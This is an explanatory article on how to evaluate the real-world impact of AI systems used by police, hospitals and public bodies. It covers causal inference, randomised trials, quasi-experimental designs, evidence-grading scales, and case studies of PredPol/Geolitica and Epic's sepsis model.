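# How deployed AI systems should be shown to work, before and after rollout

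## What does it mean to show that an AI system works?

Police forces, hospitals, schools and welfare offices use AI systems to forecast where crime will happen, estimate how likely a person is to fall ill or reoffend, draft reports and tutor pupils. Developers usually test such a system by comparing its outputs with known answers and reporting the share it gets right, but the buyer wants outcomes such as fewer burglaries or children who read better. Impact evaluation measures how much an intervention changed outcomes, compared with what would have happened without it. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) distinguishes impact evaluation from technical benchmarking and says the same principles apply to AI as to any other public programme. Evaluators study the whole AI intervention, which includes the system, the people who use it, the rules they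 follow and the actions they take based on its output.

### Accuracy, use and impact

People who say that an AI system "works" may mean that the model predicts accurately, that staff use it as intended, or that outcomes improve because of it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true of a system when another is false.

Abrol, Chia and colleagues, in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, make slightly finer distinctions. In their example of an AI helpline for pregnant women, developers first check whether the model answers correctly and passes emergencies to a nurse. Next they check whether women keep using the helpline, and then whether those who use it learn anything or behave differently. Only the last level concerns health itself. They advise funders not to demand an impact study too early, since a product that gives wrong answers or that nobody opens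 is unlikely to improve anyone's health. That order is sensible, but good results at the early levels are not a substitute for measuring health.

Using an AI system involves several steps, and any of them can fail. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026), a paper on medical risk models, separates use of the model, the clinician's decision, the treatment patients receive, and the outcome. A doctor may read a risk score and overrule it, or follow it and find no bed free. The paper compares care without the model to four scenarios with it, in which clinicians either follow its recommendations strictly or modify them, and the hospital carries out the resulting decisions either fully or only in part. Each scenario has its own expected outcome, so a log showing that staff opened the tool is not enough to establish whether it improved care.

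The second claim failed in Plainfield, New Jersey, where police bought Geolitica, crime forecasting software formerly called PredPol. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) counted 23,760 predictions for the city between February and December 2018, each for a specific police shift and a box about 500 feet across. Patrols entered the predicted box during the predicted shift in 129 cases, and officials insisted that even those were coincidences. "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all," a police captain said in The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023).

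The forecasts were also poor. Of 5,722 predictions of robbery or aggravated assault in boxes that no patrol visited, 32 (0.6%) matched a reported crime. That rate alone proves little, because robbery is rare on any one block in any one shift, but The Markup judged the software only slightly better than picking locations at random. Even perfect forecasts would have prevented no crime in Plainfield, because nobody was acting on them.

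The Markup left out the patrolled boxes because when an officer visits a box and no crime follows, the records look the same whether the forecast was wrong or the officer scared someone off. Outside policing too, acting on a forecast can interfere with measuring its accuracy.

### The outcome nobody sees

The standard definition of an effect deals with this directly. For any case (a patient, a pupil, a street) there are two potential outcomes: Y(1), the outcome with the intervention, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The effect on that case is the difference between them, and the effect of the intervention is the average of that difference over all cases:

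average effect = E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

where E stands for the average. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. "Without the software" has to mean something definite, which in practice is usually whatever staff did before, and seldom nothing at all.

However, we can observe only one of the two outcomes in each case. Holland's example is a ten-year-old who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can learn the child's test score after that year, but never the score the same child would have had after a year of the ordinary programme. The missing outcome is the counterfactual. Holland called the impossibility of observing both outcomes the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

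We learn little about whether an AI system works from its accuracy alone, as an invented example shows. A clinic has 1,000 appointments next month, and 300 patients will miss theirs if nobody calls them. A model flags 300 patients as likely to miss their appointments. It is correct for 200 of those and for 600 of the 700 it does not flag, so its accuracy is 80%. Predicting that every patient will come would be 70% accurate. A phone call brings in half of the patients who would otherwise have stayed away.

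| What staff do | Missed without the model | Missed with the model | Effect of the model | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody rings the flagged patients | 300 | 300 | 0 | 80% |
| Receptionists already knew whom to ring, and ring the same 300 either way | 200 | 200 | 0 | 70% |
| Staff ring the flagged patients, and rang nobody before | 300 | 200 | −100 | 70% |

The model is identical in all three rows but does some good in only one. It also appears most accurate where nobody acts on its forecasts, because each successful call makes a correct forecast look wrong. If the clinic double-booked the flagged slots instead of calling, the 100 patients who were wrongly flagged would wait longer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns of this last possibility, that institutions that focus only on accuracy can harm the people they mean to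 help.

Some real police departments resemble the second row. The police chief of Elgin, Illinois, wrote in a 2019 thesis quoted by The Markup that many officers thought their own experience led them to much the same predictions as Geolitica's. Rio Rancho, New Mexico, ended its contract partly because the department learned nothing new from the software, according to *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report from NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers. These are officers' impressions, and officers may overrate their own foresight, but an accurate tool can have no effect if it only predicts what officers already expect.

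Accuracy can mislead even a buyer who is only choosing between models. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) shows mathematically that a provider who picks a model for outreach on standard accuracy scores alone will not generally get the most effective programme. The clinic example helps explain why. If its staff have time for 50 calls, the clinic needs a model that is good at identifying 50 patients whom a call would sway, and the model's accuracy across all 1,000 matters little.

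### What random assignment does

Since no single case shows both outcomes, evaluators compare groups, and the comparison goes wrong when the groups differed to begin with. Suppose the clinic gives its model to a branch where 40% of patients miss appointments, and compares it with a branch where 30% do. The model cuts missed appointments by ten percentage points. Both branches now stand at 30%, and the model appears to have done nothing. Holland wrote the general form of the error, for an effect that is the same in every case:

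observed difference = effect + (Y(0) average of the treated − Y(0) average of the untreated)

Here that is −10 + (40 − 30) = 0. The term in brackets is the gap that the two groups would have had without the treatment, and nobody can observe it directly, because it includes how the treated patients would have fared untreated.

In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), chance decides who gets the intervention. Assignment is therefore unrelated to how forgetful a patient is, so the bracketed term is zero on average, and the untreated group's outcomes can be used to estimate what would have happened to the treated group without the intervention. An RCT estimates the average effect, not the effect on each individual. If a tool helps some people and hurts others, the average may not describe the effect on either group.

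Software is unusually well suited to randomised trials because an administrator can switch it on for some users and not others. The UK government suggests randomising who gets access, when they get it, or, if a tool is open to everyone, who receives training and encouragement to use it.

Groups can still differ by chance, and in a small trial those differences can hide the effect. Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect is real. With 500 patients in each group, a trial of the clinic's model would detect its effect (a fall from 30% missed to 20%) about 95% of the time, using the usual 5% significance test. With 50 in each group, it would do so only about 21% of the time, so roughly four in five such trials would find no significant effect even though the model works.

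### Atlanta's pilot

In July 2013 the Atlanta police added PredPol's forecasts of burglary, car theft and robbery to their daily planning in two of the city's six zones. Over the next 90 days total crime fell by 8% in one zone and 9% in the other, compared with the 90 days before. These figures come from *Atlanta police chief highlights innovative use of PredPol’s predictive policing* (Turner, Brantingham and Mohler, 2014). Turner was the police chief, and Brantingham and Mohler were academics who had helped to found PredPol. The department began using the software across the city that November, partly because of these results.

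A before-and-after comparison assumes that, without the software, crime from July to September would have matched crime from April to June. But crime also changes with the weather, the school year, and the arrest of even one prolific burglar. If commanders picked the two zones because crime there had been unusually high in the spring, it would probably have fallen back toward its usual level without the software, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

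Atlanta's evidence was better than a simple before-and-after comparison because it included zones without the software, where crime rose by between 1% and 8%. Comparing that rise with the fall in the zones that had the software is a rough form of difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. On these figures, the gap is between 9 and 17 percentage points, and a seasonal swing common to the whole city cannot explain it.

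Several other things could explain the gap between the two patrolled zones and the other four. Burglars may have moved from the patrolled zones to neighbouring ones, in which case the gap overstates the benefit. Crime in the two zones may already have been following a different trend. Chance is also a possible explanation, because there were only six zones. If the department had picked two at random, there would have been 15 possible pairs, so even useless software would have had a 1 in 15 chance of being assigned to the two zones with the best results. The reported figures also vary slightly. PredPol's *Atlanta crime rate reduced by 19% with Predictive Policing* (2014) gives falls of 7% and 9%, with rises of 4% to 9% in three of the other zones and no change in the fourth.

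The software also needs to be compared with what Atlanta's officers were already using to plan their days, which was maps of crime hotspots and street-level intelligence. If the pilot also brought more patrol time or closer attention from commanders, the old maps might have worked as well with the same effort. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, notes that even where forecasting the location of crime has worked, it is hard to isolate what the algorithm adds beyond a well-drawn pin map, and that stricter tests have tended to find smaller effects. PredPol may well have cut crime in Atlanta, but we can't tell from the pilot, and the citywide rollout removed the untreated zones that a longer study would have needed.

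Quasi-experiments are studies that build a comparison group without random assignment. Two kinds are difference-in-differences and regression discontinuity. Regression discontinuity can be used when a cut-off, such as a risk score of 70, determines who is treated. Evaluators compare people just above the cut-off with people just below it, who should be nearly alike. Quasi-experiments can be persuasive when the comparison group is good, and evaluators have formal scales for ranking them against randomised trials.

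### How scarce the evidence is

Education is a useful example because researchers have written so many papers on AI in the field. For the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University drew on a repository of 1,686 papers. Only 52, about 3%, met their standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Education Week's article on the review, Schwartz (2026) reported that some uses looked more promising than others and that nearly all came with caveats.

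The 3% is low partly because the repository includes descriptive studies and literature reviews that weren't designed to measure an effect. The team also used a language model for the first round of screening, which may have excluded some good papers. The pass rate among randomised trials and quasi-experiments is more informative. The newest batch of 868 papers included 201 of these, and 32 passed. So even among studies with the right kind of design, about five in six fell short of the review's standard or were dropped during screening.

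The studies that did pass repeatedly found that one of the three claims could hold without another. In several, students liked the AI tool or found the work easier but learned no more than the comparison group. In one exploratory analysis, US college students who mainly had AI draft their essays handed in better essays, but the advantage disappeared when they later wrote one unaided. Walker and colleagues describe a quasi-experiment on an online mathematics platform where some practice problems were plain text, which is easy to paste into a chatbot, and others relied on graphs. The graph problems served as the counterfactual. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and in supervised tests they did worse on text problems relative to graph problems.

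A large number of studies does not make up for weak comparisons. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported that all 39 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) of AI in education had found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws. One of the pooled experiments compared nursing students who studied three hours a week with an instructor using AI against students who had no study sessions. The first group did better, but presumably would have done so without AI. O'Neill also found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on the subject had asked specifically for research on benefits.

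### Decisions that depend on the evidence

Officials have to make decisions about these systems whether or not they have good evidence. Withdrawal, or decommissioning, means ending the use of a system after a pilot or a full rollout. The captain said Plainfield withdrew Geolitica because officers hardly used it, which does not show that it had no effect when they did. A sunset clause ends permission to use a system on a set date unless somebody actively renews it.

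Safety measures are the filters, monitors, training methods, access limits and pauses that developers or governments adopt to reduce harm from an AI model. They are interventions too, and one of the same three claims can be true of them while another is false. A filter might recognise 95% of dangerous requests in a test, while the company leaves it switched off in one of its products. Even with the filter on everywhere, the people it blocks might get the same help from another company's model, so the total harm would not change.

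## How do policing and public programmes grade evidence?

In 1996 the US Congress asked for an independent review of whether the crime prevention programmes funded by the Justice Department were working, and required the reviewers to use "rigorous and scientifically recognized standards". A team of six at the University of Maryland, led by the criminologist Lawrence Sherman, had six months to complete it. In the early 1980s Sherman had run a trial in Minneapolis that randomised whether officers arrested suspects in minor domestic assaults. In 1998 he named the wider approach evidence-based policing.

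Sherman, Gottfredson and colleagues reviewed more than 500 evaluations in *Preventing Crime* (1998) and developed the Maryland Scale of Scientific Methods to show quickly how far to trust each one. The scale grades a study's internal validity, meaning how confidently a reader can attribute a change in crime to the programme rather than to something else.

### The Maryland scale

| Level | What the evaluator compares | What this level newly rules out |
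|---|---|---|
| 1 | Crime and the programme at a single point in time | Nothing |
| 2 | Crime before and after the programme, or groups with and without it that may not be comparable | Causal direction: high crime may have attracted the programme |
| 3 | Two or more comparable groups or places, with and without the programme | History: something else may have changed over the same period |
| 4 | Many groups or places, with controls for other factors or only minor differences between them | Chance events, such as the jailing of a few active offenders |
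| 5 | Comparable groups or places that chance has assigned | Selection: the groups may have differed from the start in ways that affect crime |

Each level keeps the protections of the levels below it, so a level 4 study also deals with causal direction and history. On this scale, the before-and-after figures from Atlanta's PredPol pilot are level 2. Adding figures from the four zones without the software would raise the evidence to level 3, but only if those zones were comparable to the zones with it, which nobody showed.

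Sherman and colleagues classed a programme as "working" if at least two level 3 evaluations had statistically significant results showing that it was effective and most of the remaining evidence supported the same conclusion. They required equally strong evidence of ineffectiveness to say that a programme "doesn't work". One level 3 study could make a programme "promising", and everything else was "unknown". They considered requiring two randomised trials, but that would have left them with very little to tell Congress. Even under the lower standard, no community-based programme qualified as working, although home visits to infants by nurses did.

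The team acknowledged that this was a compromise. A programme could be labelled "works" on the basis of two studies that had not dealt with selection bias. The team also had no standard method for judging whether a result would hold elsewhere, and could only advise more replication.

Other evaluators have since adopted the scale. The What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth, a UK body that reviews evidence on jobs and growth policies, shortlists only studies that could score 3 or more, as it explains in *The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*. The centre's *Guide to scoring evidence using the Maryland Scientific Method Scale* (2016) places before-and-after studies at level 2, and difference-in-differences and matching at level 3.

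### Four ways to build a comparison group

A quasi-experiment does not assign participants at random, so it relies on an assumption about what would have happened without the intervention. The *Magenta Book* (2026), the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, covers the common designs and their weaknesses.

**Matching** compares each treated case with untreated cases that look the same on paper. When there are many characteristics to match on, evaluators often combine them into a propensity score, which is the estimated probability that a case with those characteristics would get the intervention. The assumption is that treated and untreated cases with the same characteristics X would have had the same average outcome without the intervention:

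E[Y(0) | treated, X] = E[Y(0) | untreated, X]

This fails if the groups differ in a way the data don't record. Detectives who volunteer to try an AI search tool might have the same rank, experience and caseload as their colleagues but be keener, and keen detectives may solve more cases with or without the tool.

**Difference-in-differences** allows the groups to start at different levels. It assumes that, without the intervention, both would have changed by the same amount. Evaluators call this assumption parallel trends.

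**Regression discontinuity** assumes that everything else about people changes gradually around the cut-off. Under that assumption, if a police force offers support to everyone with a risk score of 70 or more, a sudden jump in outcomes at 70 must come from the support. The assumption fails if staff raise a score from 69 to 70 for someone they are worried about, or if another service uses the same cut-off. The design also needs many cases near the cut-off, and the result may not apply to someone who scores 95.

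**Synthetic control** is useful when only one place gets the intervention. Evaluators look for a weighted mix of untreated places that closely tracked the treated place in the past, then use that mix as the counterfactual:

effect = treated place's outcome − Σ (weight × outcome) over the untreated places

Suppose that for ten years, 60% of City A's robberies plus 40% of City B's closely tracked the treated city's robberies. After the launch, City A has 200 robberies and City B has 300, so the synthetic city has 240. If the treated city has 210, the estimated effect is 30 fewer robberies. This assumes that the mix would have kept tracking the treated city without the launch. A long, close fit makes that more believable, but the assumption would still fail if a new gang raised robberies in City B.

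### A difference-in-differences example

Suppose a police force introduces an AI patrol planner in its North district at the start of year 3 and leaves South as it was. These are invented counts of burglaries:

| District | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (planner in year 3) | 560 | 500 | 420 |
| South (never has it) | 420 | 400 | 380 |

An evaluator who looks only at years 2 and 3 would calculate:

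(420 − 500) − (380 − 400) = −80 − (−20) = −60

Burglaries in South fell by 20, so the evaluator assumes that without the planner they would also have fallen by 20 in North, to 480. North had 420, so the evaluator concludes that the planner prevented 60 burglaries.

Year 1 makes this hard to believe. North was already falling by 60 a year while South was falling by 20. If North would have dropped by another 60 anyway, it would have reached 440 without the planner, and the true effect is only 20 fewer burglaries. The general form of the error is:

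estimate = effect + (change the treated group would have had anyway − change the untreated group would have had anyway)

Here that is −60 = −20 + (−60 − (−20)). Two-thirds of the apparent benefit is just the old trend.

Evaluators can check for this problem with a placebo test, which runs the same calculation on a period before the intervention. For years 1 and 2 it gives (500 − 560) − (400 − 420) = −40, an apparent effect of 40 fewer burglaries per year when the planner did not yet exist. Given this result, no one should report the estimate of 60. Even a placebo result near zero would not prove the assumption, because something else could have affected burglaries in North in the same month as the launch.

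Displacement makes the estimate wrong for a different reason. Suppose the two districts really were on parallel trends, but burglars pushed out of North by the patrols committed 15 of South's burglaries in year 3. Without the planner, South would have had 365 burglaries, a fall of 35, and North's total would have fallen by the same amount, to 465. The planner therefore prevented 45 burglaries in North and caused 15 in South, a net reduction of 30, which is half of what the evaluator reported.

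### How CrimeSolutions rates programmes

Few police chiefs have time to check the assumptions behind every study, but in the US they can consult CrimeSolutions, a website where the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research agency, rates programmes. To be included, a programme needs at least one randomised trial or quasi-experiment from 2000 or later that measures at least one behavioural outcome, according to CrimeSolutions' *How We Rate Programs*. Since March 2025 reviewers have rated each outcome separately, so the same programme can be rated effective at reducing arrests and ineffective at reducing drug use.

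CrimeSolutions' *Calculating Outcome-Based Program Ratings* sets out the arithmetic. Reviewers give a study 0 if they are not reasonably certain that the programme caused the change, and 1 if they are. They add a point if they know what the programme was meant to achieve and how, and another if they can confirm that staff delivered it as planned. They then average the scores, giving randomised trials a weight of 1 and quasi-experiments 0.75. A trial that scores 3 and two quasi-experiments that score 2 and 1 come to:

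(3 × 1 + 2 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.75 + 0.75) = 2.1

Separately, reviewers pool the effects found in the studies. An outcome is rated "effective" if the pooled effect is positive and statistically significant, no individual effect is negative, and the average study quality is above 2.1. If the effects meet the same conditions but quality is lower, the rating is "promising". If quality is above 2.1 and the pooled effect is not significant, the rating is "ineffective", and significant harm is rated "negative effect". All other outcomes are rated inconclusive.

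This ranks designs much less strongly than the Maryland scale does. The 0.75 weight matters only when reviewers combine different kinds of study. If a programme has just one study, the weight cancels out, and an excellent quasi-experiment scores 3, the same as an excellent randomised trial.

There is some reason to doubt the "ineffective" label. In one of the site's worked examples, two studies of arrests both favour the programme, and the pooled effect is 0.296 on a standardised scale. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from −0.009 to 0.601. The interval just includes zero, so the result is not significant, and the programme would be rated "ineffective" if the studies were good enough. But the best guess from the data is that the programme helps, and a larger study might well have confirmed it. The economist Jennifer Doleac told The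 Trace (2021), a news outlet that covers gun violence, that reviewers should mark mixed or thin evidence as "more research needed". NIJ replied that it would review the wording. The 2025 rules do at least separate harmful programmes from useless ones, which the old system grouped together.

Under that older system, reviewers found the evidence inconclusive for 42% of the programmes they examined. Of those they rated, they judged 13% effective, 60% promising and 27% ineffective, according to CrimeSolutions' *How We Rated Programs Prior to 2025*.

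Wheeler (2025), in *I scraped the Crime solutions site*, reported that NIJ had cut the programme's funding. Wheeler, a criminologist who had reviewed studies for the programme, copied the roughly 800 ratings in case the site disappeared. The site's methods pages now carry a notice that nobody is updating them, so American police may not be able to rely on the site for ratings of new AI tools.

### What the UK government advises for AI

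The UK government's guidance on AI interventions, introduced in section 1, is a companion to the Magenta Book. It tells evaluators to first look for a way to run an experiment, and to use other designs only once they have ruled that out. The government also expects many AI projects to need more evaluation than ordinary projects of the same size, because they are untested and their side effects are hard to predict.

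The ways to randomise suggested in the guidance include staggering when staff get the tool and denying some of them access. Staff will accept staggering more readily, because everybody gets the tool eventually. But the comparison ends when the late group joins, so it may miss slow effects.

Randomising encouragement to use a tool, which evaluators call an instrumental variables design, requires an extra calculation to estimate the tool's effect. Suppose that training raises the share of officers who use a report-writing tool from 30% to 60%, and the share of reports finished on time rises by three percentage points. The training led 30 in every 100 officers to start using the tool, so the effect on those officers is about 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 percentage points. This assumes that the training helped only by getting officers to use the tool. If it also reminded them about deadlines, the estimate would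 include the effect of the reminder.

In one of the guidance's hypothetical cases, a good trial leads to a doubtful conclusion. A department randomly gives some grant officers an AI system that flags possible fraud. Each group handles about 20,000 applications. Officers with the system reject 10% and those without it reject 5%, a difference of about 1,000 rejections. The department can't directly observe whether each rejection was right, so it looks at appeals and finds no difference between the groups in the proportion of rejections appealed or overturned. The UK government takes this as a sign that the system did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications.

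But with the system, the same proportion applies to twice as many rejections. If applicants overturn 4% of them, 40 people win their appeals without the system and 80 with it. The system may still be worth having, since most of the extra rejections could be correct, but about twice as many honest applicants would have to appeal. Some wrongly rejected applicants in either group might also never appeal.

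Under the guidance, evaluators should record exactly what staff did before they had the tool, and collect baseline data early. This mattered in Atlanta's pilot, where officers already had hotspot maps. Baselines are harder to find when a tool does something new, or replaces work whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as a briefing.

Tools that keep changing are a bigger problem, because a randomised trial works best when the intervention stays the same and an AI supplier may replace the model halfway through. The UK government's answer is to evaluate in stages, with quick studies during small tests and pilots and a fuller one after rollout. Evaluators should record which model staff used and how they used it, and plan to repeat the evaluation if the system changes substantially.

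### The 2026 Magenta Book

The UK government published a new edition of the Magenta Book in May 2026, the first revision since 2020. The government's *Summary of Magenta Book Updates* (2026) lists six areas of substantial change: value for money, "Test and Learn", benefits management, transparency, AI, and programmes aimed at particular places. The AI material is mostly about evaluators' own use of AI, which they must disclose. People remain responsible for checking and interpreting the findings.

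The additions on Test and Learn and on transparency probably matter more for anyone evaluating an AI system. Test and Learn means trying parts of a policy on a small scale, changing them and trying again, which is how many software teams already work. The UK government recommends it where a problem is complex or uncertain, but says it doesn't replace an impact evaluation of the finished product. A team that has improved its chatbot ten times knows that the latest version beats the previous one on whatever it measured, but may still not know whether people are better off than they were with the old phone line.

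The transparency changes promote pre-registration, in which evaluators publish their questions and planned analysis before they see any results. They can change the plan later, but they have to say so and explain why. Pre-registration guards against picking out a lucky result. If a tool has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes and an evaluator tests each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

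Departments must also list all evaluations planned, live or completed from April 2024 onwards on a public register. Sherman and colleagues asked for a central registry of crime prevention evaluations in 1998, because journals tended not to publish null results. The Magenta Book also tells evaluators to publish their power calculations, and to aim for more power where missing a real effect would be serious, for example because a policy might do harm.

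### What the College of Policing asks of forces

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, advises forces that buy or build AI. Its *Impact evaluation* calls a randomised trial the most robust method and suggests difference-in-differences if a trial is not feasible. Forces should consider an independent evaluator for higher-risk tools, and will almost certainly need one if they want a national rollout.

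The College wants forces to evaluate more than a tool's main outcome. They should work out in advance which groups the tool might affect differently, and check whether it reduces or amplifies racial disparities. They should also monitor whether officers apply their own judgement or just accept the tool's output. If a tool is meant to save time, forces should find out how officers use the time saved, since it helps the public only if they do something useful with it. Forces should then send the evaluation to the College, whatever the results.

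Most of this is sound, but the College's suggestion to fall back on difference-in-differences when a tool arrives alongside many other changes could mislead. That design can't separate the effects of changes that reach the same officers at the same time. If North got the patrol planner, a new commander and 20 extra officers in the same month, the calculation would give a single combined effect for all three. The UK government recommends theory-based methods in such cases.

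The College also suggests asking suppliers to pay for an independent evaluation. A small force may have no other way to afford one, but this gives the supplier influence over a study that could reduce its sales. Publishing the study plan and agreeing in advance that the force will release the results would help limit that influence.

### Mechanism, context and rights

A police force could follow all of this, obtain a level 5 study and still not know whether to buy the tool. Critics of evidence rankings argue that the rankings reflect how well a study isolates an effect, but leave out why the effect occurred, where it would occur again and what harm it did to people who do not appear in the crime figures.

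*Introducing EMMIE* (Johnson, Tilley and Bowers, 2015) illustrates the first two points with CCTV in car parks. Cameras might cut crime because police catch thieves in the act, because thieves see the cameras and stay away, or because drivers see them and remember to lock their cars. The second and third require visible cameras, and the first requires someone to identify and catch offenders. A manager who knows only the average effect of CCTV on crime could install hidden cameras that nobody watches and see no drop in crime.

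Johnson and colleagues therefore proposed scoring systematic reviews, which gather all the eligible studies of an intervention, on five dimensions: the **e**ffect, the **m**echanism behind it, the **m**oderators (the conditions that strengthen or weaken it), **i**mplementation and **e**conomic cost. Each dimension gets a quality score from 0 to 4. For mechanism, a review scores 0 if it does not explain how the programme might work, and 4 if it tests a theory with data collected for the purpose. They recommend reporting the scores separately rather than as one overall number, because different dimensions may matter to different practitioners or at different stages of policymaking.

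The College of Policing uses EMMIE in its online crime reduction toolkit, which shows the finding and the quality of the evidence in separate columns (*About the crime reduction toolkit and EMMIE framework*). The toolkit lists the effect of prison and other custodial sentences on crime as an "overall rise", with "strong" evidence, and the effect of electronic monitoring of offenders as "mixed findings", with "very strong" evidence. Separating the two avoids some of the confusion over "ineffective" at CrimeSolutions. But EMMIE ratings rely on systematic reviews, and a new AI product is unlikely to have enough studies for one.

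Theory-based methods can help sooner. Evaluators write down each step by which the intervention should work, then use documents, interviews and data to check whether those steps happened. In realist evaluation, they test which mechanisms operate in which contexts. In contribution analysis, they assess whether the intervention contributed to a change, taking other causes into account. In Plainfield, the patrol records were enough to show, without a control group, that Geolitica could not have had much effect.

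These methods are better at ruling an effect out than at measuring one. The UK government notes that none of them gives a precise effect size, so they can't show whether a tool is worth its price. It is also easy to tell a plausible story about a programme that everyone hopes will succeed. For complicated tools, both the UK government and the College recommend using a trial or a good quasi-experiment to measure the effect and theory-based work to explain it.

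Effects on people's rights are harder to include. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*, a widely used collection of policing studies that relies on the Maryland scale, includes only studies that measured crime or disorder, so it leaves out those that looked only at fear of crime, police legitimacy or use of force. If officers cut burglary by stopping large numbers of innocent people, the tactic could look like a success in such a collection.

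Part of this problem comes from the choice of outcomes, which evaluators can change. They can count wrongful stops in a randomised trial as easily as burglaries, and can compare them between ethnic groups if the sample is large enough. If a minority makes up 10% of a 1,000-person trial, each arm has only about 50 of its members, and the evaluator could easily miss a serious harm to them. The UK government suggests recruiting more people from small groups for this reason.

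Even a very large study cannot settle whether the police should be allowed to do something. If facial recognition found many wanted people in a shopping street, it would still be a legal and political question whether scanning everyone else there was acceptable. In the College's process, the chief constable decides whether the benefits found in the evaluation justify the risks found in testing.

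## What can be shown before a system is rolled out?

Buyers can rule out many bad AI systems before anyone relies on them. Testing usually starts with old records and ends with small-scale live use, so a system that fails early does little harm.

| Stage | What testers do | What they can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Score the system on records whose outcomes they already know | Whether it can pick out the right cases at all | Whether it works for other people or later cases |
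| Another place or later period | Score it on records that played no part in building it | Whether its accuracy carries over | Whether it copes with live data |
| Silent trial | Run it on live cases and hide its output from those who decide | Its accuracy in real conditions, and how many cases it would flag | What staff would do with the output |
| Limited live pilot | Let some staff act on the output | How staff use it, common harms and, with a good comparison group, its effect | Rare harms, slow effects and what happens at full scale |

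Only a live pilot can measure an effect on outcomes. Before it starts, it needs an agreed stopping rule, a list of results that would end it. Without one, a team that has spent years on a tool will probably find reasons to continue the pilot.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hospitals want early warning of it because prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had built and tested it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

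Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, much worse than Epic's own figure. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

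Some of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria. One member of the team said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes were too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so on past data the model could get credit for flagging cases the doctor had already noticed.

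Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would be appropriate for doctors and nurses and would reduce false alarms, as Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold. A better defence is that Michigan was only one hospital. Across several outside tests, the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Because the results vary so much, a hospital needs to test the model on its own patients.

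Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. For each health system, they found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Encounters with sepsis | Score needed to catch 60% | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
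|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites, but even at MetroHealth, which had the best AUC, four in five flagged patients did not have sepsis. Sepsis was so rare there that a small error rate among patients without it produced more alerts than the real cases did. The alert thresholds also varied a lot between sites. At Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

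Measured accuracy also depends on what is counted. In these figures, the model counts as correct if any score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold. Wong and colleagues also assessed each 15-minute score separately, and sepsis followed within four hours for only 2% to 4% of the high scores. Both calculations are legitimate, but the second is closer to what a nurse needs to know when deciding whether to respond to an alert.

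Epic produced a better model after the criticism, but many hospitals kept the worse one. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first. In the cases the new model caught, its score typically crossed the threshold between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before doctors first acted as if they suspected sepsis. That might be early enough to save lives, but confirming it would require comparing patients treated with and without the alerts.

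### Silent trials, deliberate and accidental

A silent trial avoids the problem from section 1 that acting on a forecast can change whether it comes true. The four health systems in the sepsis study used the new model for alerts and ran the old one silently in the background, so only the old model's accuracy could be measured without this problem. The study's definition of sepsis required a doctor to have ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert could look correct because it prompted a doctor to order both, or look wrong because it prompted treatment that prevented organ damage. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, so the distortion was probably not large.

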